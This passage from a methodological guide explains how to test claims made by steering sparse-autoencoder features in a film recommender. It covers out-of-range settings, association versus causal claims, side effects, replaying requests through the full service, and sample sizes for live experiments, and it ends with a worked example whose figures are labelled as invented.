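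The inspector should record the popularity, age and main genres of the recommended items along with the target attribute, and report accuracy separately for different groups of users. But each extra measure makes a chance result more likely, so an unexpected side effect needs separate confirmation.

Large changes to a feature's strength can also give later layers vectors unlike those in training. The model's output may then reflect how those layers handle unfamiliar input rather than how they use the feature. In the genre study, the autoencoder never produces negative strengths, so a setting of −2 puts the model in a state that no real history would cause. A setting of 5 exceeded most values in the data.

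Evidence from language models suggests that a test can mislead when it changes signals elsewhere in the network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the parts of a network thought to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and checking whether the output stays the same. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four automatic methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases of this kind, so replacing those signals had contributed to the error. Nobody has run the same test on recommenders, but steering also changes the input to later layers, so it may cause similar errors.

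As a precaution, the inspector can record the range of each feature's strength across real users and keep the steered value below, for example, the 99th percentile. The inspector should also check that the whole steered vector is no farther from its nearest real neighbour than real vectors usually are from theirs. An effect that grows gradually from small changes is more convincing than one that appears only at extreme settings.

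### What a successful intervention supports

Even a well-controlled intervention supports a narrower claim than people often make. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe or a correlation shows that a feature is associated with science fiction. Steering shows that changing the feature changes the recommendations on average, under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the model has an internal variable for science fiction that it normally uses to choose films.

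The steered direction may combine several attributes, and other directions may have the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment on language models in which changing the apparently correct direction altered the behaviour as expected, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it. Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction represents only science fiction, or that no other direction would have the same effect.

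The inspector should try both raising a feature and removing it, because the two tests show different things. Suppose a feature appears to represent a taste for science fiction. If raising it produces more science fiction, the feature is sufficient to shift the recommendations. If the model recommends just as much science fiction after the inspector removes the feature, the model has another way to represent the same taste.

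Counterfactual claims concern a particular case, such as whether a given user would have been recommended *Alien* without the feature. Most recommenders return the same scores for the same input, so the inspector can rerun that user's history with the feature set to zero. The result shows how that edit changes the user's list, but not what the model would recommend if the person liked science fiction less, because that person would have a different history and many other features would differ too.

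Lin and Liu propose that anyone who makes a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if they fail. Steering a recommender assumes, among other things, that the autoencoder's errors are unimportant and that the change affects little besides the chosen feature. Comparing the recommendations before and after reconstruction tests the first assumption, and measuring side effects tests the second. The proposal is reasonable, though the evidence that it is needed is thin. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions. A second sample of 30 led to the same conclusion, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, and most authors would put their assumptions in the main text.

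People who use interpretability tools often read too much into them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used two popular tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. Many trusted the tools too much or used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. These tools differ from neighbour lists and autoencoders, but the risk is similar because a fluent name can make a feature look as conclusive as a chart.

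Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They call this a pilot study, and the result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. An inspector can avoid the ambiguity by writing "raising this feature put more science fiction in the top ten" instead of "this feature encodes science fiction".

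### From the model to the service

The steering studies described here all used recorded data and measured what a single model would recommend. In a live service, the model's list passes through filters and later ranking stages before anyone sees it. Steering might raise the share of science fiction among 500 retrieved candidates from 10% to 20%, but if a rule allows at most two films per genre in the final ten, many users will see no difference.

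Later stages can also create effects that are absent from the model, and inspecting the model's vectors will not explain them. If a service removes films rated for adults from children's profiles, its recommendations will differ by age even if the user vectors contain no information about age. A homepage that plays trailers automatically may attract clicks to new releases even if the model ranks old and new films equally.

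Replaying a sample of saved requests through the complete system, with and without the change, can show whether a finding affects recommendations. Recording the items that remain after each stage identifies where an effect shrinks or appears. This test needs no live users. It should use the number of items that people see, because a change at ranks seven to ten is irrelevant if the screen shows five.

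Replaying requests still doesn't show what people will do. That takes a live experiment, with users assigned at random and an outcome chosen in advance. Small effects require large groups. If a fraction p of users normally start a recommended film, a common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group to detect a change of size δ:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Detecting an increase from 5% to 5.25% takes about 120,000 users per group, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it exists.

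Retraining can contaminate such an experiment. If the service trains its next model on clicks from both groups, the effects of the change will gradually reach the control group. The service can avoid this by keeping the models fixed during the experiment or by training a separate model on each group's data. Even then, a positive result reflects the whole change, including its side effects. To attribute the result to science fiction in particular, the service would need a third group that receives a random change of equal size.

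### A record of one finding

The following record uses invented figures for a film service that has a sequence model and an autoencoder with 2,048 features. The inspector looked for features related to 20 attributes.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| First observation | Feature 812 has the highest correlation with science fiction, 0.41 |
| Written claim | Raising feature 812 increases the share of science fiction in the top ten |
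| New users, and films with labels hidden during the search | Correlation of 0.33; after shuffling, 99% of the highest correlations are below 0.14 |
| Five new seeds | A matching feature appears in four runs |
| Raising the feature within its usual range | Science fiction rises from 14% to 31% of the top ten |
| 99 random features, changes of equal size | Science fiction ends up between 11% and 18% |
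| Accuracy | NDCG@10 falls from 0.100 to 0.096 |
| Side effects | Almost all the added films date from before 1990 |
| Revised claim, tested on users not used before | Science fiction from before 1990 rises from 5% to 20% of the top ten |
| Replay through the complete system | The same films rise from 5% to 8% of what users would see |
| Live experiment | Not run |

The inspector had to change the claim because of the side effects. Newer science fiction hardly increased, so the original label was too broad, and the narrower version needed its own test. The replay then showed that a later ranking stage removes most of the older films.

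The inspector can therefore report that raising feature 812 within its usual range makes this model recommend more pre-1990 science fiction and lowers NDCG by 4%. A corresponding feature appeared in four of five retrained models, though the inspector steered it only in the original model. Little of the effect appears in the recommendations viewers see, and the inspector doesn't know whether they would watch the extra films.
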